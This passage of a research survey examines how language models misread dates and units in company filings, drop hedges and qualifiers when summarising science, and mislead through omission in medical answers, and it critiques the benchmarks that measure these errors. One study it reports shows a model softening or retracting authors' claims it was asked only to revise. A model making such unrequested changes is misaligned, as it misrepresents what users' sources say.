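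In *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, Gonehal, Wen and Novey point out that the usual score in clinical tests, the share of claims that the evidence supports, can't distinguish a model that uses the evidence from one that had already learned the same claims in training. They propose running the model twice with identical prompts, changing only the evidence, and measuring how much of its hallucination the evidence prevents. An auditor of a commercial assistant usually can't do this, because the company controls what the assistant retrieves.

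An audit does not detect misreadings that leave the answer correct. If *m* is again the share of answers that rest on a misreading, and *s* is the chance that such an answer is correct anyway, even a perfect auditor finds misreadings in only *m*(1 − *s*) of answers. If that auditor finds them in 10 per cent of answers and a fifth of all misreadings leave the answer correct, the true share is 0.10/0.8, or 12.5 per cent. If half of them do, it is 20 per cent.

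Luck probably explains fewer of the correct answers about news, which tend to state names, dates and amounts, although some questions in the EBU study were as simple as "Is Türkiye in the EU?"

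## Tests on documents: the wrong period and the wrong unit

An auditor who sees only an answer and its source can rarely tell how an error arose. Researchers who build a test choose the documents and work out the correct answers beforehand, so they can sort the wrong answers by type and sometimes trace an error to the step that caused it. Company accounts suit this kind of test well because almost every number in them can only be understood with a date and a unit printed elsewhere on the page.

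### How a number loses its date and unit

Someone reading a printed table can find the date at the top of the column and the unit at the top of the page. A language model usually receives the table as a string of text. For example, in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the tables in Chinese company reports into plain text, JSON (a format for structured data) or lists of values before giving them to models. A row might then read "Inventories, 1,204, 1,187". To tell which year the second number belongs to, the model has to match its position in the row to the position of a heading that may be hundreds of words earlier. If it is off by one position, it takes a real number from the right row but the wrong year.

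Units are even easier to lose, because accounts often state them only once, in a note such as "in millions" above the table. RAG software cuts long documents into chunks and retrieves only some of them. Xiong and colleagues used chunks of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), each repeating the last 50 tokens of the previous one. If a table is split between two chunks, the second contains the note only if the note falls within those 50 tokens. Otherwise the model may receive the numbers without their unit and have to guess, and a checker that sees the same chunk can't tell whether the guess is right. Developers can avoid this by copying a table's heading into every chunk that holds part of the table.

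Readers can mistake the period a number covers even when the date is next to it. A company whose financial year runs from April 2022 to March 2023 may call it fiscal 2023, while a database lists it under 2022. Interim reports often give totals since the start of the year, so an analyst who wants the cash flow for the fourth quarter has to subtract the first nine months from the full year. For one of their questions, Tong and colleagues deliberately left out the nine-month reports, so the correct response was "insufficient information". The annual figures were still included, and showed operating cash flow rising from 4.6 million yuan to 105.9 million. A model that used them would report growth of about 2,200 per cent, which is right for the year but doesn't answer a question about the quarter.

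Legal texts cause similar trouble when they contain both an old rule and its replacement. Suppose a regulation sets a duty of 10 per cent, and an amendment further down raises it to 12 per cent from 1 July. A model asked about a shipment in August can quote the 10 per cent rule. An entailment check that compares "the duty is 10 per cent" with only that sentence will pass the wrong answer.

### Wrong years in company filings

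*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about documents that 43 companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2020 and 2025. A third of the questions concerned a single extract, a third compared companies, and a third followed one company over several years. In the main test the models received the correct extracts, so a failed search could not explain their mistakes.

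Three LLM judges graded each answer and sorted any errors into 13 types. One type, "time mismatch", covers using the wrong period or misidentifying the fiscal year or quarter. Another, "units and scales", covers misused units, confusion of ratios with absolute values, and wrong currencies.

The best model on the multi-year questions, GPT-5 with web search, got 43.5 per cent right, compared with 85.9 per cent for human experts. Misreadings may account for only a few of its other answers. The judges called 32 per cent of its answers partly correct, meaning they left something out but contained no factual error, and 24 per cent incorrect.

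Time mismatch made up 5.03 per cent of the errors on the multi-year questions, a larger share than on either of the other tasks. Misunderstanding the question was far more common, at 35.38 per cent. An example is listing what happened each year when the question was about the trend.

The 5 per cent probably leaves out some wrong periods, because the classes overlap. A fabricated year counts as a made-up number, and false claims about trends have their own class, with 8.43 per cent of the errors. In one example, a company's filings gave a share of revenue as 70 per cent in 2022 and 65 per cent in 2023. The model swapped the two figures, which turned a fall into a rise. The error labels may also include some false alarms, because the researchers kept a label if any one of the three judges had assigned it.

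The main finding on units is that models with extra training in finance made fewer errors of precision, units and calculation than general open models on questions that drew on several documents. That may not mean they read units better, because an empty answer can't contain a unit error. On the company comparisons, 37 per cent of their answers were empty or off-topic, compared with 24 per cent for the general open models.

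Jiang and colleagues also had a search component choose the extracts, and GPT-5 then got at most 18.8 per cent of 500 sampled multi-year questions right. Part of the difficulty was finding the right year. A search based on matching words found evidence from the correct year 94.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.7 per cent for a search based on similarity of meaning. Companies repeat much of their wording from one annual report to the next, so two paragraphs can be nearly identical in meaning and differ only in the year.

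### When the label means another year

Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, found a much higher share of period errors. They gave AI agents, models that can use software tools, 500 questions that each had a single number as the answer. The agents used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In eight of the set-ups, they could query a database from Daloopa, the financial data company that employs both researchers. Agents in those eight set-ups made 501 errors, of which 213 (43 per cent) involved confusing the period. In the most accurate set-up, Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning, the share was 29 of 46 (63 per cent).

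These shares are not directly comparable with the 5 per cent in *Fin-RATE*. An agent that has to return one number can't be faulted for a missing comparison or a muddled trend, so the remaining kinds of error make up a larger share of its errors. The best set-up made period errors on 5.8 per cent of all 500 questions.

Many of the errors came from the database's labels. It labeled each financial year by the calendar year in which it began, so agents that needed the year to March 2023 requested 2023 and received figures for the year to March 2024. The database also filed company forecasts under the date of the announcement instead of the period they covered. One question was about the low end of the revenue forecast that the software company Domo gave in March 2021 for the first quarter of its fiscal 2022. The answer was $56.5 million, but agents searched under the forecast quarter and found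 $60 million, from a later announcement.

Agents made a similar mistake with quarters. Smith & Wesson's financial year ends in April, so its fourth quarter of fiscal 2015 fell early in calendar 2015, but agents requested the last quarter of the calendar year.

Accuracy by financial year-end supports this explanation. Agents answered about 96 per cent of questions correctly for companies whose year ends in December, whether or not the companies traded in the United States. For non-US companies whose year ends in March, they answered 64.7 per cent correctly, although the sample was small (11 of 17 questions).

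A user who opened the database record would not have noticed the error about the financial year, because the record is labelled 2023 and contains the number in the answer. To find the error, the user would have needed the company's original filing or a note on how the database names its years. Kim and Huang suggest that adding such notes to the tool's description could address nearly two-thirds of the best set-up's errors. This is plausible, since the agents understood the questions, but Kim and Huang did not test it.

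### Grading a converted unit

A grader has to accept the correct amount when it is written in different units, and reject a different amount that happens to have the same digits. Kim and Huang's judge, GPT-5.2, received the correct answer and written rules for comparing it with the response. It first had to find the number in the response that matched the question's period and unit, then work out the sign, remove the commas, and convert the units before comparing. Under these rules, "$1.5 billion", "1,500 million" and "1500000 thousand" are the same answer.

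Kim and Huang reviewed all 524 responses that the judge initially rejected in the eight set-ups with database access. They found 13 false alarms (2.5 per cent), mostly over signs, rounding, or which number the judge picked from a response with several. They did not check the responses that the judge accepted, so the rate of false passes is unknown.

The rules allow at least one kind of false pass. According to the paper, an answer that gives the wrong period is incorrect, but the instructions for the final comparison mention only the converted amount and its sign. Suppose the question asks how much a company earned in fiscal 2020, the correct answer is $472 million, and an agent replies that the company earned $472 million in 2019. The judge should reject the reply, but the comparison step doesn't require it to.

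### One question or a whole table

Tong and colleagues compared asking models for a single financial value with asking them for a table of several measures over several periods. The models worked from complete financial statements that averaged about 16,000 tokens, much longer than the extracts used in many earlier tests.

One example concerns net assets, which are a balance on a particular date. Calculating their growth over a year requires the balance on the same date a year earlier. A quarterly balance sheet shows the current balance next to the one from the start of the year, so the year-earlier figure has to come from an older report. When the question was only about the net asset growth of one company, Xinlaifu, the model used the correct prior-year report. When it had to fill a table with four growth rates for another company, Tongdahai, it used the start-of-year balance from the adjacent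 column and gave −3.25 per cent instead of the correct −4.22 per cent.

If Tongdahai's net assets were 100 a year earlier, the two percentages imply that they were about 99 at the start of the year and 95.78 at the end of the quarter. The fall from 100 to 95.78 is 4.22 per cent, and the fall from 99 is 3.25 per cent. The model's figure is therefore correct for a different period. Neither percentage is printed in the accounts, so a checker could not simply search for the number and would have to choose the right balances and redo the calculation.

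The same shortcut gives the right answer in a full-year report, because the balance a year earlier is then the balance at the start of the year. A model that always used the adjacent column would answer every such question about full-year reports correctly, and its mistake would appear only in quarterly and half-year reports.

Tong and colleagues attribute the mistake to the demands of producing the table. They argue that keeping to a rigid format uses up capacity the model needs for reasoning, so it falls back on the nearest number. The model applied the rule correctly when it had one value to find, so ignorance of the rule is not the whole explanation. The example is weaker evidence for their explanation, because the two answers concern different companies with different reports. The same model might have made the same mistake if it had answered a single question about Tongdahai. Asking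 that question many times, alone and as part of the table, would separate the effect of the table from ordinary variation.

The overall scores are also inconclusive. The table gives accuracy on 483 single values and 157 tables, both when the prompt included the formula for each measure and when it didn't.

| Model | Single value, with formula | Table, with formula | Single value, no formula | Table, no formula |
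|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 70.7% | 64.9% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 66.9% | 60.9% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.5% | 72.8% | 58.2% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (small) | 62.4% | 26.5% | 48.2% | 12.5% |

Every model scored lower on tables, but a table counted as correct only if all its values were right, and the average table had 7.75 values. If Gemini had an independent 79.6 per cent chance of getting each value right, it would complete only about 17 per cent of tables without an error. It completed 70.7 per cent, which would require about 96 per cent accuracy on each value. The comparison is rough, because values in the same table tend to be right or wrong together and some of the single questions were deliberately unanswerable. But the lower scores are not evidence that models read individual values less accurately when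 filling a table. A user who needs a whole table without mistakes can still expect more failures.

The scoring method could also miss wrong periods. It collects the numbers from the model's table and checks that each required number appears among them, but not which cell it is in. Under the published formula, a model that swapped the 2023 and 2024 figures would receive full marks.

The answer key also appears to have at least one problem. A worked example adds a company's selling, administrative and financial expenses over twelve months. The three printed totals add up to 3,918.49 in units of ten thousand yuan, but the official answer is 3,606.24. The paper attributes the difference to unspecified accounting adjustments. A model that read every figure correctly and followed the formula would fail this question. Experts reviewed the test set before use, so such cases may be rare.

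The paper discusses unit errors mainly in relation to small models, with around 35 billion parameters. One such model had to give a negative amount in units of ten thousand yuan. It found the right values in the accounts but misplaced the decimal point, answering −1,936.82 instead of −19,368.16. The paper presents this as a typical case but does not report how often it happened, so it provides little evidence about larger models.

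### Remedies

The largest improvement in Tong and colleagues' tests came from putting the formula in the prompt. For measures that depend on time, the formula specifies which periods to use. A twelve-month total, for example, is the last annual figure plus the latest year-to-date figure, minus the year-to-date figure for the same period a year earlier. With formulas, Gemini's accuracy on tables rose from 38.2 to 70.7 per cent, and GPT-5.4's accuracy on single questions that combined periods with accounting knowledge rose from 38.8 to 58.3 per cent. These gains don't show how much of the problem was choosing the period, since a formula also specifies which items to include. Someone also has to know the right formula in advance, which is realistic for a firm that calculates the same measures every quarter but less so for a user with a one-off question.

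Training helped less. Tong and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on 6,301 worked solutions from Gemini. Without formulas, its accuracy rose from 47.9 to 56.5 per cent on single values and from 15.3 to 19.1 per cent on tables, or six more correct tables out of 157.

Xiong and colleagues instead use a second model call to review the answer, which can send it back for another attempt. On a retry, their system retrieves more text and prompts the model to be more careful. In one case they describe, the source gave a company's revenue "in millions" and the model copied the number as plain dollars. The reviewing call flagged the inconsistency, and the second attempt got the unit right. The paper prints placeholders instead of the company's name and figures. It also puts the error at a factor of 1,000, although leaving out "in millions" makes a number a million times too small.

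It is also unclear how the judge could have rejected that answer. According to the paper, half of the judge's score comes from its number check, and a first attempt needs 0.5 to pass. The copied digits appear in the source, so the answer would reach 0.5 on that check alone. The check would not have caught the missing "in millions", because the paper leaves unit conversion to future work. Either the system did not follow the published formula or something else triggered the retry.

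In a second example, a retry corrected a wrong year, apparently by luck. The question asked for Apple's revenue in fiscal 2023 and how it compared with 2022. The first answer gave $394.3 billion for 2023, but that was the 2022 revenue. The judge sent the answer back because the comparison was missing and did not mention the wrong year. The second attempt correctly gave $383.3 billion for 2023, down 2.8 per cent from $394.3 billion. If the question had asked only for 2023 revenue, the judge might have accepted the first answer.

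The results over all 150 questions suggest that such luck is limited. Without the reference answers, the judge sent back 33 answers, and the retry corrected 12 of them. The first attempts were right on about 80 questions (53 per cent), so 12 corrections would raise accuracy to about 61 per cent, well below the 86 per cent the system reached when its judge could see the reference answers. Even if all 33 rejected answers were wrong, the judge must have accepted more than half of the roughly 70 wrong first attempts.

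Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that retries did not improve exact accuracy on numbers, because the retries mostly completed partial answers instead of correcting misread ones. They attribute 18 per cent of the remaining failures to units and 15 per cent to periods. If these are shares of the 21 answers still wrong after a retry, they amount to about four unit errors and three period errors. The system ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a newer judge might catch more errors. Experiments with planted unit errors can measure that directly.

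## Comparisons of summaries with their sources: lost qualifiers

If a model misreads a year or a unit, someone can usually check its number against a single correct value. A lost qualifier is harder to test for, because a text has many acceptable summaries. Researchers therefore compare the wording of a summary and its source to judge whether the summary's claims are stronger.

### What disappears

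The invented sentences below show five common changes.

| What is lost | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Drug X may reduce asthma attacks. | Drug X reduces asthma attacks. |
| Population | Drug X reduces asthma attacks in adults under 65. | Drug X reduces asthma attacks. |
| Condition | Drug X reduces asthma attacks when patients also use a steroid inhaler. | Drug X reduces asthma attacks. |
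| Past tense | Patients who took drug X had fewer attacks. | Patients who take drug X have fewer attacks. |
| Association | Exercise is associated with fewer attacks. | Exercise prevents attacks. |

Changing a study's past tense to the present extends its finding from the people studied to everyone like them. An association between exercise and fewer asthma attacks means only that the two occur together. People with mild asthma may exercise more because they have fewer attacks, in which case the exercise isn't preventing attacks.

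Real summaries often contain several of these changes. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example from ChatGPT-4o. An abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In the model's summary, every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". The present tense extends the finding beyond the women in the study, and "lowers" turns an association into a cause.

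### Summaries of research papers

Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and some of them also summarised 100 full medical articles. Two researchers coded each text as "generalised" or "restricted". They chose "generalised" if the text's conclusions contained a generic (a claim about a whole category without a number or a word such as "many"), a finding in the present tense, or a recommendation. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing who had written the summaries, and largely agreed with them.

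This coding measures how widely a claim applies, not how certain it sounds. Dropping "may" from a sentence would not change its code. Presenting an association as a cause would not change it either, if the original was already in the present tense.

Experts had summarised the same 100 articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, so Peters and Chin-Yee could compare the models' summaries with theirs. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the models did not generalise 4.85 times as often. If 30 per cent of the experts' summaries had a generalised conclusion, their odds would be 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The models' odds would then be about 2.08, which corresponds to 68 per cent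 of their summaries.

The ratio covers only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. It leaves out the Claude models, whose summaries of abstracts were not significantly broader than the originals.

Models generalised conclusions more often when the prompt told them not to introduce any inaccuracies, with odds 1.90 times as high as with a plain request (95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The table gives the share of summaries with a generalised conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves had one.

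| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The instruction also didn't mention scope or tense, so it didn't indicate that "reduces" was a less accurate summary than "reduced". That could explain why the instruction failed to help, but not why it made the summaries worse. They tried only one wording, so other ways of asking for accuracy may have a different effect.

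Newer models have since replaced all ten. The 2026 tests described below measure different things, so they can't show whether these rates have fallen.

### From "may" to "is"

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied certainty instead of scope. They asked models to rewrite single sentences in ways that should have kept the meaning. In one case, a radiologist had listed chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on a chest X-ray, and the model's paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

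The researchers used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, half of which contained a hedge or similar marker. Models paraphrased the scientific sentences or rewrote them as *New York Times* reporting. They paraphrased the radiology sentences or simplified them for patients.

To measure changes in certainty, Belem and colleagues showed GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, the original and the rewrite without revealing which was which. The model rated which text communicated the main finding with more certainty, on a five-point scale with "no clear difference" in the middle. It then repeated the comparison with the texts in the opposite order. If it chose a different text each time, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

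The judge was validated against 129 people's ratings of 240 pairs of texts. Its ratings correlated at 0.47 with the human consensus, compared with 0.34 for the average individual. But the raters agreed only weakly with each other, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one human rater, but many of its individual verdicts are open to dispute.

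In the main test of five mostly small models, the share of rewrites that changed a sentence's certainty ranged from 30 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano to 49 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. Certainty changed more often in scientific sentences than in medical ones. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. However, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often in scientific sentences, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it in medical ones.

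Belem and colleagues also tested larger models on two of the tasks. The table shows increases and decreases separately, where the decreases are all changes minus the increases.

| Model | News rewrite: more certain | News rewrite: less certain | Radiology paraphrase: more certain | Radiology paraphrase: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
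| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

The models erred in different directions. GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty of scientific findings twice as often as it raised it, but did the opposite with radiology reports. A user who knew only that models tend to sound too sure would correct GPT-5.4's news rewrites in the wrong direction.

Some of the change in the news task may come from the style of science journalism, which favours phrases such as "scientists have discovered". The judge found a change in certainty in 23.9 per cent of the news sentences that people had written about the same findings, well below any model's rate. The human writers may have had more context and different aims, so the comparison is rough.

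Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase, and of 40 per cent after paraphrasing its own output four more times. In the scientific sentences, most of the change occurred in the first rewrite. When software summarises a document and then summarises the summary, checking each version only against the previous one could miss a gradual drift from the original.

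The researchers added three instructions to the prompt: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and keep the level of certainty. With these instructions, the share of rewrites that changed the level of certainty fell from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent for paraphrases of scientific sentences, and from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent for news. The instruction about certainty roughly balanced the increases and decreases, so the rewrites no longer overstated certainty on average, but about two in five still misstated it.

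Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, had opposite effects in the two studies. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 per cent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and recommend the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty at 0 than at their usual setting of 1. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so both results may be right, but users can't rely on a lower temperature as a general remedy. Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that change the certainty, but they have not yet tested this.

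### Reports and edits by newer models

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested systems that search many documents and write a report. It calls a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. In one example, a report concluded that one method of generating images was more promising than another. In a paper it cited, people preferred the first method's images, but the paper's results table showed that method scoring lower on an automatic test.

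To find such cases, the researchers extracted each report's main conclusions and had two AI agents search the documents it cited, one for support and the other for anything that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A judge then scored each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and the researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. On the largest of their four sets of questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research.

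Most of these conclusions scored exactly 3, so the totals depend heavily on what the judge counts as a 3. The totals also include more than misreadings, because a conclusion can match the passage beside it and still be smoothed if another document in the same report suggests the opposite. Some systems may not have read the relevant passage at all, since Luna opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited.

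Other tests show newer models adding qualifiers that aren't in the source. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, took 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT and asked 12 models to revise them to withstand peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38 per cent of the original claims and retracted another 7.9 per cent, for instance by replacing an explanation of a result with a statement that the comparisons did not establish that explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12 per cent and retracted 0.4 per cent.

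Two doctoral students checked a selection of Astra's changes against the full papers. Most of the retractions corrected a claim that the authors had overstated, but most of the added qualifications gave a careful reader no new information. So a retraction can correct the science and still misrepresent what the authors wrote. An editor may want such a correction, but someone who asked for a summary would not.

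The added caution depended on the request. When asked only to polish, none of the models added unsupported qualifications. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of review, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added as many as they did for peer review. Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite in older models, which claimed more than the source when asked for accuracy. The tasks differ, but the two results suggest that a general request for accuracy is a poor way to preserve qualifiers, because models may claim either more or less than the source.

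### When readers disagree about the meaning

When a summary uses generics, it is often unclear how broad its claim is, and therefore whether it has broadened the source's claim. "People benefit from a Mediterranean diet" could mean that some, most or all people do. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how different readers interpret such sentences. They showed research conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge. Participants rated how widely it applied on a scale from 1 ("only to the people studied") to 5 ("all people"), and how credible it was.

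The table shows how the ratings of generics differed from those of laypeople, in points on the five-point scales.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A biomedical researcher could therefore write a generic statement with a fairly narrow meaning, and a model could pass it on unchanged to a layperson who reads it more broadly. Conversely, a model that treats "reduced attacks in the trial" and "reduces attacks" as nearly equivalent might make a change that a scientist would reject.

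The researchers acknowledge that these ratings don't isolate the meaning of the sentence. A psychologist may understand a sentence as a claim about everyone and still rate it low because she doubts the claim. A model's survey rating also doesn't establish how the model handles the same sentence when summarising.

Participants also chose the wording they thought best for a statistically significant finding that a treatment works. Of the human participants, 64 per cent chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6 per cent chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek usually chose the same wording as the humans. Even the past tense, which Peters and Chin-Yee treat as the cautious option, drew objections. One participant thought that "was an effective treatment" could mean that the treatment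 had stopped working.

Some sentences have no agreed meaning that a summary can be checked against. An LLM judge will still mark the summary right or wrong, and if it interprets generics as ChatGPT-5 does, it may disagree with the scientist who wrote the source. Developers can avoid part of this problem by requiring summaries to state who was studied, since "adults in the trial" is less open to interpretation than "people".

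### Which omissions matter

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that Peters and Chin-Yee count normal summarising as error. He writes that readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means, while an abstract is deliberately cautious. Scientists themselves generalise much further in the discussion sections of their papers. Without a rule that separates reasonable inference from exaggeration, the study measures only how closely models keep to the wording of the abstract.

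Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims are sometimes justified and useful, and they did not assess whether the evidence warranted the ones they found. But they reply that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get the claims in that text.

Summarising does not seem to require broader claims. The experts at NEJM Journal Watch also had to shorten the articles, and their conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the originals. Belem and colleagues found changes in certainty even in paraphrases of single sentences, and differences in length did not fully explain these changes. Keeping the past tense and the phrase "in adults" adds only two words to a summary.

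The claim that abstracts are especially cautious is also doubtful. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an OpenAI model rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the discussion sections stated it less strongly than the abstracts did. These ratings come from only one model, and a discussion can state the main result cautiously while speculating widely about what it means. Still, a model that reads only the abstract may accurately repeat an overstatement. *SciZoom* (2026), a study of machine-learning papers, also reports that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8 per cent less common in abstracts after language models came into use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" remained about as common as before. The timing is consistent with language models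 having caused the change but does not prove it.

Grawitch is right that a rule is needed. One candidate is to ask whether the source still supports the sentence after the omission. Suppose a trial report contains three statements:

> Drug X reduced asthma attacks in all age groups under 65. Some patients under 65 developed a rash. The trial took place in nine hospitals.

Leaving out the hospitals does no harm, because the other statements remain true without them. But if a summary shortens "Drug X reduced asthma attacks in all age groups under 65" to "Drug X reduced asthma attacks in all age groups", a reader could infer that the drug helps 80-year-olds, which the report doesn't support. Shortening "Some patients under 65 developed a rash" to "Some patients developed a rash" leaves a statement that the report does support. A rule that summaries must always keep the population would therefore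 be too strict, because whether a qualifier is needed depends on the statement.

This test settles some of the disputed cases. Peters and Chin-Yee describe a trial in which weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for that group but left out the 26-week period. The omission matters because a reader could infer that the benefit lasts for years, which a 26-week result can't establish.

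The test is less decisive when only the tense changes. An abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek's summary used "is associated". Peters and Chin-Yee count this as a broader claim. Whether a reader may infer that the association holds outside the study depends on how well the participants represented other patients, which neither sentence describes. Grawitch's objection is strongest in this case and weaker where a summary removes an explicit limit in the source.

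### Accurate sentences that mislead

Every sentence in an answer can pass this test and the answer can still mislead. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, argue that readers draw conclusions from what an answer leaves out, because they expect it to include whatever matters for their decision. A patient who reads a list of complications without being told how rare they are may reasonably assume they are common.

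In one study, researchers put 178 medical queries to Google's AI Overview and Perplexity. Some concerned 13 diagnoses that most doctors consider doubtful. When the query was just the name of the condition, every answer mentioned the controversy. When the query asked for the condition's symptoms, which presupposes that it exists, only 56 per cent of Google's answers and 69 per cent of Perplexity's mentioned it. In the other answers, each symptom listed might match the cited page, but the reader would not learn that the condition itself was in dispute.

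Other queries were about the complications of 28 medical procedures. Only 4 per cent of Google's answers and 5 per cent of Perplexity's gave figures for how often complications occurred, and at most a tenth mentioned the benefits. The researchers used GPT-4o to label the answers and spot-checked its labels. The systems and GPT-4o are now old, so the percentages may no longer hold, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

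Some of their examples involve the qualifiers discussed above. Asked whether to have a double mastectomy, a system replied that many patients choose one for reasons such as avoiding the return of cancer. That is true, but according to the source, the operation prevents no more cancer than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations. Asked whether antibiotics cause colon cancer, a system began with "yes", although the research had found only an association. Another answer described a rise in undiagnosed diabetes from 10.3 to 11.6 per cent as a "significant increase". In the source, "significant" meant statistically significant, but many readers would take it to mean large.

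Wong and colleagues consider the objection that a system should return only what the user asked for. Someone who asks about complications may already know the benefits, and adding them would treat her as if she can't judge for herself. They reply that people tend to search for information that confirms what they already believe, and that specialists can use separate tools. The reply is more convincing when a summary omits how often a complication occurs than when it omits benefits. A patient who asks about complications has not asked about benefits, but she would almost certainly want to know whether a complication affects one patient in ten or one in ten thousand.

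They propose that systems consider why the user is asking and what she is likely to conclude from the answer. An entailment check can't do this by comparing each sentence with its passage, since every sentence in a misleading answer may be supported. A developer could instead check for facts that certain kinds of answer must include, such as the frequency of each complication. Someone with medical knowledge would have to list those facts, and the list would cover only the questions she had anticipated.

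## Planted-error experiments: what automatic checkers catch and miss

In a planted-error experiment, researchers run a checker on a correct text and on a copy with one known mistake. They can then measure how often the checker accepts an incorrect answer (*f*) and how often it accepts a correct one (*a*), two rates that had to be assumed in the earlier calculations.

Because researchers choose which errors to plant, they can also report results for each type. But these errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make, such as losing units or misaligning columns in company accounts. Planted errors also make the claim false, so these experiments can't measure how checkers treat correct answers that rest on a misreading.

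### Units, scales and relations

Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, built a test from 1,500 sentence pairs. Each pair has an evidence sentence from a scientific paper and a summary of it, and the checker must assign the summary to one of five classes.

| Class | What the summary does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Restates the evidence, possibly in equivalent units | 0.5 mol/L becomes 500 mmol/L |
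| Unit error | Gives a quantity with a different physical dimension | 12 nM (amount per volume) becomes 12 mg/mL (mass per volume) |
| Scale error | Keeps the dimension but is wrong by a factor of ten or more | 92% becomes 9.2% |
| Relation error | Reverses a comparison, attaches a value to the wrong thing, or changes a number by less than a factor of ten | "After 24 h" becomes "after 48 h" |
| Unsupported | Adds a superlative, a cause or a claim of significance | "The highest ever reported" |

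These names differ from everyday usage. Reading thousands of dollars as millions is a scale error here, because both are amounts of money. Mistaking the 2024 revenue of $44.6 million for the 2025 revenue of $48.2 million is a relation error. None of the classes covers a dropped qualifier.

Zhang also wrote a rule-based checker that converts units and uses no language model. It works through these steps:

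1. It looks for 20 trigger phrases, such as "highest", "due to" and "statistically significant". If one is in the summary but not in the evidence, the verdict is "unsupported".
2. It extracts every quantity from both sentences as a number, a unit and a position in the text.
3. It puts the quantities into a standard form, for example by changing "M" to "mol/L" and writing out scientific notation as a decimal.
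4. It matches each quantity in the summary with the quantity in the evidence that describes the same property of the same thing.
5. It compares the physical dimensions of each matched pair. If they differ, the verdict is "unit error".
6. If the dimensions agree, it divides the summary's value by the evidence's value and takes the base-10 logarithm. If the result is 1 or more, or −1 or less, the verdict is "scale error".
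7. It looks for reversed comparisons and values attached to the wrong thing, which are relation errors. If it finds none, the verdict is "correct".

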